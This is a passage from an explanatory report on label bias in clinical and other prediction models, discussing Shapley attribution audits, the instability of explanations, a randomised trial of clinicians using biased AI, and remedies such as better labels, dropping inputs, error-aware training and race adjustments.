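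The other reply, which Caraker and colleagues also recommend, is to report correlated inputs as one group with a single total. In every model in the table above, the two columns together account for the whole gap of −1.8 points. This total is faithful to the model in use and remains stable under retraining, so it is the better choice for tracing transmitted label bias.

When combining attributions for related inputs, an auditor should add the signed values for each patient before taking absolute values. Importance rankings usually average the absolute Shapley values of each input, which removes their signs. For the fourth model, this gives 2.5 points for registration and 1.0 for billing, or 3.5 in total, compared with 1.5 for the first model. Someone must also decide which inputs to group, and if a group contains both the clinic and a relevant diagnosis, its total cannot show which of them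 is responsible.

### A low value for the group is no reassurance

An auditor who looks only at the attribution for the patient's group can be misled, because a model's predictions can differ widely between groups even when that attribution is low. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) gives an example, using a tool that checks a dataset for bias by training a small neural network on it. On American census records, with income above $50,000 as the label, race had an average importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. Yet the network predicted a high income only 56% as often for one racial category as for the other.

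Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari conclude that race probably acts through correlated inputs. That is plausible, but the two numbers are not enough to show it, because a gap in predicted income could also result from real differences in education or working hours. The tool also splits every characteristic into two categories at a numerical cut-off. They concede that this is unsuitable for characteristics with more than two values, and race has five in these data. The results describe the tool's own network, and another model trained on the same records might behave differently.

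Averaging over all patients can also make group membership look unimportant simply because one group is small. Suppose the fictional hospital's model received group membership as an input and subtracted 5 points from its prediction for every patient in group B. The average absolute Shapley value of group membership would be 2.5 points if the two groups were equally large, 0.9 if group B made up a tenth of the patients, and 0.2 if it made up a fiftieth, even though each patient in group B would lose the same 5 points in all three cases.

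As an earlier example showed, the group's Shapley value can be zero for every patient, in both the interventional and the conditional version, while the predictions still depend on the group. Mougan and colleagues prove that a value of zero rules out this dependence for a linear model whose inputs are all independent of one another. But a proxy input is by definition correlated with the group, so the proof does not apply to models with proxy inputs, where an auditor would need it.

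### Testing the whole pattern of attributions

Mougan and colleagues look at the attributions of all inputs except group membership, taken together. They define a model as giving *equal treatment* if these attributions carry no information about a person's group. Predictions are the sum of the attributions plus a constant, so equal treatment guarantees the same distribution of predictions in both groups. Predictions can also have the same distribution without equal treatment, because differences in the attributions can cancel out in the sum, as they did in the data on commuting times.

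The test uses the "inspector" described earlier, a second model that predicts a person's group from their Shapley values. The researchers train the inspector on one part of the data and measure its AUC on another. Under equal treatment, an inspector can exceed 0.5 only by chance, so a significantly higher AUC is evidence against equal treatment.

The fictional hospital's model, which uses only breathing rate and clinic attendance, shows what the test adds. Ranking patients by the model's predictions separates the groups with an AUC of only 0.60, because breathing rate affects the predictions far more than clinic attendance does. The Shapley value for attendance is negative for every patient who attends and positive for everyone else, so an inspector using these values can reach an AUC of 0.80.

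An auditor could also reach 0.80 by predicting the group directly from the clinic column, without any model. But that test would indicate a problem even if the hospital's labels were correct and the model ignored the clinic. Mougan and colleagues simulated this situation with 10,000 people and an input that was related to the group but not to the outcome. Inspectors given the raw inputs indicated a problem that the model didn't have, while the one given only attributions stayed close to 0.5.

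A failed test shows that the groups differ in some input that the model uses. Ferrara (2026), one of the test's inventors, makes a stronger claim in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, that an inspector which beats chance proves that the model treats groups differently. This is open to dispute, because in one sense the hospital's model treats them the same. It applies the same formula to everybody, and two patients with the same inputs get the same attributions whichever group they belong to. In the census data, Mougan and colleagues found that education contributed strongly to unequal treatment between racial groups, and they call it a discriminatory proxy. Whether education is one depends on why it predicts income and on whether the recorded incomes are right.

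### Reference patients and random samples

Explanations can also change while the model stays the same. To calculate an interventional Shapley value, the software fills in absent inputs with values from a set of reference patients, so the result can depend on which patients the analyst chooses.

For the model 19 − 3Z, a patient who attends the clinic has a Shapley value of −1.5 points if the reference set is the whole hospital. The value is −2.4 if the reference set contains only group A, where few patients attend, and −0.6 if it contains only group B. All three values are correct, because each compares the patient with different people. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions such as the choice of reference set, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the ones they made.

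Software usually draws a random sample of reference patients to save time, which adds noise. With 100 patients drawn from the whole hospital, the clinic's value would typically move by about 0.15 points from one run to the next. This noise can reverse the order of two inputs with close values, but it doesn't matter when the clinic is far ahead of the next input.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, each time drawing 100 new reference cases, the number commonly used in SHAP tutorials. For a neural network trained on the records of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. For the same kind of network on a diabetes dataset with 392 patients, the top-ranked input stayed the same about 96% of the time. Confident predictions did not reliably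 have more stable explanations.

The Shapley values changed little, and nearly all the runs looked stable by a standard measure of distance between two sets of values. The rankings changed because several inputs had similar values, so a slight shift was enough to reorder them. A doctor who sees only a list of the "top three reasons" is relying on the ranking, which is the unstable part of the result.

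Either retraining the model or resampling the reference cases can be the larger source of instability. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally mattered more on small datasets and resampling more on large ones. Caraker and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the breast cancer dataset of 569 patients, rerunning the explanation of one neural network made 11% of input pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87% unstable.

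More reference cases help, but they take a lot of computation. Explaining 9,000 borrowers once, with only 100 reference cases, took Hwang and colleagues about a day on a data-centre processor. A common shortcut is to summarise the reference cases with a few typical ones. This made the explanations much more repeatable, but on the borrower data the top three inputs often differed from those found with the full reference data. An auditor who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would miss this difference.

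The choice of reference set affects the gap between groups less than it affects one patient's explanation. In a linear model, the reference average enters every patient's Shapley value in the same way, so it drops out when we subtract one group's average from the other's. The clinic contributes −1.8 points to the gap whether the reference set is group A, group B or the whole hospital. In models whose inputs interact, the choice of reference can affect the gap too, but an auditor who compares groups still has a more reliable starting point than a doctor who reads one explanation.

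### Patients who could not exist

Filling in absent inputs can create unrealistic patients. When the software replaces one of the two clinic columns and keeps the other, it produces many patients who attend the clinic according to registration but not billing. Only 5 real patients have this combination. A linear model extrapolates predictably to such patients, but a more flexible model has learned almost nothing about them, so its predictions for them are guesses, and its Shapley values depend partly on those guesses.

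In images, the software typically blacks out regions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as containing a tumour. Blacking out parts of the scan that had nothing to do with the tumour changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, blacking out regions systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy", so an attribution method could treat an irrelevant region as evidence of a tumour.

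Their remedy leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small correction to its outputs, fitted so that predictions for altered inputs agree with those for the intact ones. On the brain scans, it improved the explanations from SHAP and LIME, another widely used method, by a standard measure. But the correction is fitted to the model's own predictions for intact inputs, so if biased labels made those predictions too low for one group, it will preserve the error.

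The same weakness allows deliberate deception. Sridhar and colleagues cite studies, the earliest from 2020, on how a developer could build a model whose explanations hide its use of race or gender. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that someone can change an attribution almost at will while barely changing the prediction. Transmitted label bias requires no intent to deceive, but a hospital that buys both a model and its explanations from one supplier has reason to keep a check that does not involve the explanations, such as comparing the average predictions for real patients in each group.

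### What clinicians notice

Even a stable explanation that accurately reflects the model helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. The best-known test of this with clinicians is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023), a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

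Each clinician first judged two cases alone. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biases was to give patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heat maps, which showed the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With a biased model, the heat map could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

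| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a substantial benefit is possible, but heat maps of this kind are very unlikely to have undone all of the damage.

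This agrees with the earlier study of bird and dog photographs, in which people judged a faulty model by its predictions and made little use of its attributions. Conditions in both studies differ from those of a label audit. The clinicians read written cases online instead of examining real patients. They saw heat maps, which might be harder to question than a short list of named inputs. The biases were also crude, and the clinicians could compare each prediction with symptoms and test results that pointed to another diagnosis.

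Someone at the fictional hospital would have less evidence to work with. For a patient who attends the clinic, the explanation would show clinic attendance lowering the estimated risk by 1.5 points. Nothing in the patient's chart would contradict this, because no doctor can distinguish a true risk of 20% from a predicted 16% at the bedside. The pattern appears only in a comparison of many patients from both groups, which whoever maintains the model would have to make.

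## Remedies: better labels, fewer inputs and corrected training

Suppose the fictional hospital has concluded from random blood tests that its device misses cases in group B. The hospital can't go back and measure last year's patients' oxygen levels, so the old labels will stay wrong. The model's developers can look for a different label, remove inputs from the model, or account for the device's errors during training.

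### A different label

In the cost study, predicting chronic conditions instead of spending almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top-scoring group. Both labels came from the same database. Slides from the National Academies describe a study of knee arthritis in which the better label was harder to find. Hospitals keep X-rays with radiologists' readings, but rarely with patients' own reports of pain, so the researchers used a research dataset of 4,172 people that contained both X-rays and pain reports.

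Black patients in these data reported more pain than other patients, even when radiologists had graded their X-rays as equally severe. The cause might be something outside the knee, such as stress. It might also be that the radiologists' standard, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, fails to capture some damage, since its developers worked with white British populations decades ago. To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's pain score from the X-ray alone. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose images they had not used in training.

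| Adjustment for severity | Remaining pain gap between Black and other patients (100-point scale) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement, because surgeons operate more often when the X-ray looks bad. Under the usual grade, 11% of Black patients' knees had both severe pain and severe arthritis. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while keeping the total number of knees counted as severe the same, raised the figure to 22%. Nobody knows yet whether surgery would help the additional patients.

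Reported pain may itself be biased. X-rays can reveal race, so if Black patients reported more pain for reasons outside the knee, a network that recognised race could predict part of that difference, just as the clinic predicts the device's errors. This possibility weakens the slides' argument that if an image predicts pain, the pain must be in the knee. The researchers checked that the network's score still predicted pain within each racial group, so the network can't have learned race alone, but some of the 43% may still have come through race.

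In another experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients. Its score still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. That network could not have learned to predict more pain for Black patients, because its training data contained none of their reports. Networks trained on groups of the same size that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The difference could come from learning kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients or from recognising race, and the experiment can't separate the two.

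How much this matters depends on the true outcome. A patient's report is about as direct a label as one can get for predicting pain, but it is a proxy label for finding knees that surgery would help, and any pain that starts outside the knee then adds error to the label.

### Taking inputs away

Often there is no better label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding inputs can do harm when the label is biased. Developers usually respond to weak data by adding inputs because they assume that useless ones do no harm.

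Let X be the inputs that stay in the model and Z the one in question. Write Ŷ_XZ for the best prediction of the label from both, and Ŷ_X for the best prediction from X alone. The theorem compares their squared errors against the *true* outcome:

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)].

If the result is positive, the model is better without Z. The two variance terms measure how much Z improves predictions of the label, and their difference is never negative. Including Z therefore helps only if the covariance term outweighs that difference. The covariance term measures whether the larger model's predictions vary with the true values among patients with the same X.

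The rule is simpler when Z enters the prediction as a single linear term. Developers should drop Z if, given the other inputs, it is uncorrelated with the truth or its correlations with the label and the truth have opposite signs.

The hospital's clinic input has no correlation with true oxygen, so under the rule it should be dropped. With the clinic, predictions of 16% and 19% miss the true risk of 20% by 4 points and 1 point, for a mean squared error of 8.5. Without it, the prediction is 17.5% for everyone, and the error is 2.5², or 6.25. The theorem gives the same difference of 2.25, which is the variance of the two predictions.

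This improves the predictions only on average. Predictions for patients who don't attend the clinic were 1 percentage point too low and are now 2.5 points too low. If the hospital orders a blood test for everyone with a prediction of at least 18%, it will now test nobody. To correct the predictions, the hospital would need to use its random blood tests to estimate the overall true rate, then multiply every prediction by 20/17.5.

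Using arrests as a label for crime, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how an input can be related to the label and to the true outcome with opposite signs. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Something similar could happen with diagnoses. Of two patients with the same number of recorded conditions, the one who rarely sees a doctor may well be sicker, while the frequent visitor will collect more new diagnoses.

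Developers can't apply the rule using the hospital's records alone. They can calculate the clinic's correlation with the label, but its correlation with the truth depends on how many cases the device misses, which the records don't include. All four rows below fit those records equally well.

| Share of group B's cases missed | True risk, clinic patients | True risk, other patients | Effect of dropping the clinic on mean squared error |
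|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 19% | Rises by 2.25 |
| One seventh | 18% | 19.5% | No change |
| One quarter | 20% | 20% | Falls by 2.25 |
| Two fifths | 24% | 21% | Falls by 6.75 |

The break-even point comes where the true difference between clinic patients and the others is half the recorded one.

The researchers tested the idea on the synthetic patients that Obermeyer and colleagues released with the cost study. They trained one model on 150 inputs describing demographics, current health and past spending, and another on only the 128 that describe current health. Both predicted future cost. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 inputs at once,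 the test doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse. They removed the inputs that they judged not to bear directly on health, and the cost data can't confirm that medical judgement.

Where no true label exists, they suggest testing a range of assumptions. They did this for 25,918 felony arrests by simulating who would really reoffend. Among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, they varied the relation between arrest in a heavily policed area and reoffending. Leaving out the arrest location helped whenever that relation was negative, and keeping it helped only when the relation was positive enough.

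### Inputs chosen by experts

Isley and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show how to choose which inputs to drop. They propose that experts instead list what the model *should* consider. For the master's programme whose scores they had altered in favour of men, they and the admissions staff wrote 396 criteria, covering matters such as coursework, work experience and the contents of reference letters. Language models scored each application on every criterion, and these scores replaced the text embeddings as inputs.

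A model could predict gender from the criteria with an AUC of only 0.62, compared with almost 1 from the embeddings. Swapping an application's gender cues had practically no effect on the predictions, even at the largest injected bias. The new models also selected the most gender-balanced classes and the ones with the highest true scores. When the researchers gave a model both the criteria and the embeddings, it predicted the biased scores better and the true scores worse, as the theorem implies.

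Removing gender from the embeddings worked less well. One method made each number in the embedding uncorrelated with gender, which pushes the programme towards admitting men and women at equal rates even if one group is better qualified. Another averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This penalised women because it removed the original model's slight preference for the female versions, which had probably made up for missing information.

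However, the experiment suits the method unusually well. Admissions officers gave the "true" scores and admissions staff helped write the criteria, so the criteria should contain most of what determines those scores. Doctors' judgments don't determine a patient's blood oxygen, so criteria written by doctors could miss more of what predicts it. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade is also an expert criterion, and a knee model restricted to it would have missed whatever the neural network found in the X-rays.

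Models can also give legitimate criteria the wrong weights. In another simulation, the researchers added a bias in favour of economics, business and engineering degrees, which more men than women held. The gender-swap test still detected no bias. But the models learned the bias because field of study was one of their criteria, and the quality of the selected classes fell as the bias grew.

At the hospital, experts would keep breathing rate as an input and reject the clinic. The model would then predict 13.1%, 17.5% and 21.9% for slow, medium and fast breathers. Multiplying these by 20/17.5 would give the true risks of 15%, 20% and 25%, because both groups have the same mix of slow, medium and fast breathers. If the model also used coughing, and group B coughed more, the device's missed cases would make coughing look less serious than it is, and no single multiplier could correct that.

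### Building the errors into the training

Developers who know how often the device fails can correct for it more directly. Let h(x) be the true risk for a patient with inputs x. The device would label such a patient positive with probability h(x) in group A and 0.75 × h(x) in group B. The developers fit these probabilities to the labels, instead of fitting h(x) alone. With the clinic as the only input, the fit is perfect when h(x) is 20% for everyone, because the predicted label rates then match the observed 20% in group A and 15% in group B. After training, the developers drop the factor of 0.75 and use h(x), which doesn't require knowing a patient's group.

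*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) offers a general tool for correcting bias during training. Developers describe the source of the bias in a short program, which is then used to train a neural network to predict the true outcome. For label bias, the program needs the chance of a missed case and of a false alarm in each group.

They tested the method on 856 students with known exam results. The training labels were guesses about who would pass, made by people whom other researchers had primed to underrate male students. The method predicted the real results better than other bias corrections did, although the others scored better against the guesses. It did better still when they assumed that nobody had guessed a pass for a student who failed. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, which may have been too few to estimate how often that happened.

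The error rates must come from outside knowledge or from a small set of patients with both kinds of label. Adriaensen and colleagues don't learn them together with the model, because many combinations of error rates and model fit the data equally well. For example, a true rate of 25% in both groups, with the device missing 20% of cases in group A and 40% in group B, would also produce recorded rates of 20% and 15%. The error rates needn't be exact. In simulations with an error probability of 0.3, nearby guesses worked almost as well as the correct value.

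*Reweighting* gets the same result by changing how much each record counts. If each positive label in group B counts as 4/3 of a patient and each negative label as 16/17, the group's recorded rate rises from 15% to 20%. If the recorded difference between the groups were real, the same weights would add cases that never existed. Isley and colleagues object to such corrections because they rest on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels.

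A different set of weights can correct for missing tests. If only a tenth of patients with certain symptoms get a test, each tested patient can count as ten, to represent the nine who weren't tested. This assumes that who gets tested depends only on the recorded inputs and chance. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. When that chance is very small, a few patients get very large weights and the estimates become unstable. Poor overlap is common because doctors often follow rules about whom to test.

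Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that avoids these weights. They first train a disease model on tested patients only, and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of being tested, t̂. Then they alternate between two steps. In one, tested patients keep their results and untested patients receive the disease model's current estimate as a provisional label, Q. In the other, they refit the disease model's predictions, ŷ, by minimising

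Σ [L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(Y′, ŷ × t̂)],

where L is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The first part keeps predictions close to the provisional labels. The second part compares the recorded label with the chance that a patient is both ill and tested. A recorded negative therefore pulls the prediction down strongly if similar patients usually get the test, and not at all if they never do.

In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and tested the lower-risk group twice as often, counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657. The new method reached 0.787. Training on tested patients alone did slightly better, at 0.815, but its AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst simulation, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

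Chang and Wiens also used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture, and hid some of the sepsis labels according to invented testing rules. Their method came close to a model trained on all the labels (AUC 0.620 against 0.633). Three alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients, though one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

The method assumes that a patient's group affects testing but not disease, once the inputs are known. With this same equal-risk assumption, the fictional hospital's doctor could already have identified the gap as error. If the groups really differ in ways the inputs don't capture, the method can treat a real difference as the result of missing tests. It also can't learn anything about a kind of patient that nobody tests.

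### Finding undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease

A recorded diagnosis shows that a patient has a disease, but a missing one is only weak evidence that the patient is healthy. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats patients without a recorded diagnosis as unlabelled, not healthy. The study used records of 97,403 older patients at UCLA Health, of whom 4,250 had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

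The researchers first treated patients as healthy if they looked less like diagnosed cases than any diagnosed patient did. They then added likely cases in each racial or ethnic group, aiming to match outside estimates of the share of that group with Alzheimer's. They trained a final model on the enlarged set of labels and chose a separate cut-off for each group. The method assumes that the outside estimates apply to UCLA's patients, and that doctors are more likely to miss cases that look healthy. The second assumption fails if doctors dismiss obvious symptoms in some groups, which the researchers list as a cause of missed diagnoses.

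| Group | Recorded diagnoses | Outside estimate | Cases according to the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 18.7% |
| African American | 5.8% | 18.6% | 22% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.3% | 14% | 18.5% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 19.3% |

The model found 77–81% of cases in each group, compared with 39–52% for a model that counted undiagnosed patients as healthy. But a "case" meant anyone with a diagnosis or an indirect sign of Alzheimer's, such as a related code or drug, and the researchers had not checked the charts. They also chose the cut-offs to match the share of patients with a diagnosis or such a sign, which explains why the last column is so far above the outside estimates (more than twice as high for East Asian patients). Patients of a large health system may be sicker than the general population, but many people with indirect signs probably don't have Alzheimer's.

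The evaluation is also partly circular, because a code for memory loss was the only sign of Alzheimer's in 45% of the undiagnosed "cases" and memory loss was the model's second most important input. When the researchers removed that code from the definition, the share of cases the model found fell to 59–68%. Genetic data provide a more independent check. In three of the groups, patients whom the model classified as cases had higher genetic risk scores than the rest, but among African Americans their scores were slightly lower. The scores came from studies of Europeans and may work poorly for other groups.

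### Should race be an input?

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warned that race adjustments in medical algorithms may direct attention and resources towards white patients. Many of these adjustments are fixed parts of a formula, as in the old kidney equation. The effect of race is harder to judge in a model that learns from data, because it depends on what is wrong with the data.

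Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue for including race when an input is less reliable for some patients. They predicted which of 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants developed it slightly more often than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more didn't know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%).

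A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for White participants but left them almost unchanged for Black participants (0.98). A model without race applies a single multiplier, 1.26, to everyone. It therefore gives family history too little weight for White participants and lowers predicted risk too much for Black participants who report none. Adding race and letting the effect of family history vary with it raised the Black share of the half with higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model ranked Black participants by risk only slightly better (the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611), but its predicted risks were closer to the observed ones in both groups.

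Zink and colleagues caution that adding race may not help if the label is biased. Their own label came from cancer registries, death records and surveys, which should be more reliable than a measure of spending. If their label missed more cancers in Black participants, perhaps because they were screened less, the adjustment would be too small but still in the right direction.

Hospital admission is a more doubtful label, since it records doctors' decisions rather than patients' needs. For *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston, with and without race as an input. Adding race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The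 AUC rose only from 0.838 to 0.839.

The model with race may have learned to repeat a bias in which doctors admit White patients more readily than equally sick Black patients. Or the Black patients who came to the emergency department may have been less ill in ways the other inputs didn't capture, in which case including race improves the predictions. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it tested both models on the same admission decisions.

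The earlier example of a breathing sensor that reads two breaths too low in group B illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the model is linear, each extra breath again adds one point of risk, and breathing rates have the same average and a standard deviation of two breaths in both groups. The breathing sensor, the oxygen device or both may be at fault.

| What is wrong | Average true risk in group B | Average prediction without the group | Average prediction with the group |
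|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 20% | 19.2% | 20% |
| Device | 20% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Sensor and device | 20% | 16.3% | 15% |
| Nothing, and group B is healthier | 15% | 17.5% | 15% |

Adding group membership as an input corrects the sensor's error and captures a real difference between the groups. However, it also passes the device's error on to the predictions in full, just as adding race passed on the bias in the cost label. When both the sensor and the device are wrong, adding group membership still removes the sensor's error, but the average prediction for group B moves further from the truth.

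Group membership can help with a biased label if developers use it only during training. In the model 20 − 5G, the device's error is confined to the term −5G. If the hospital sets G to 0 for every patient, the model correctly predicts 20% for both groups. Parikh and colleagues do something similar with images, training a network to imitate how each group's images were outlined and then having it outline every image in the style of the group with the better labels.

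This method requires that patients with the same inputs have the same true risk, and that developers know which group has the better labels. If the hospital chose group B as its standard, everyone would get a prediction of 15%. Parikh and colleagues also tried choosing the standard automatically, by taking the group whose labels the network fits more closely early in training. They acknowledge that this group's images may just be easier. At the hospital, the rule would pick group B, because labels with fewer positives are easier to fit.
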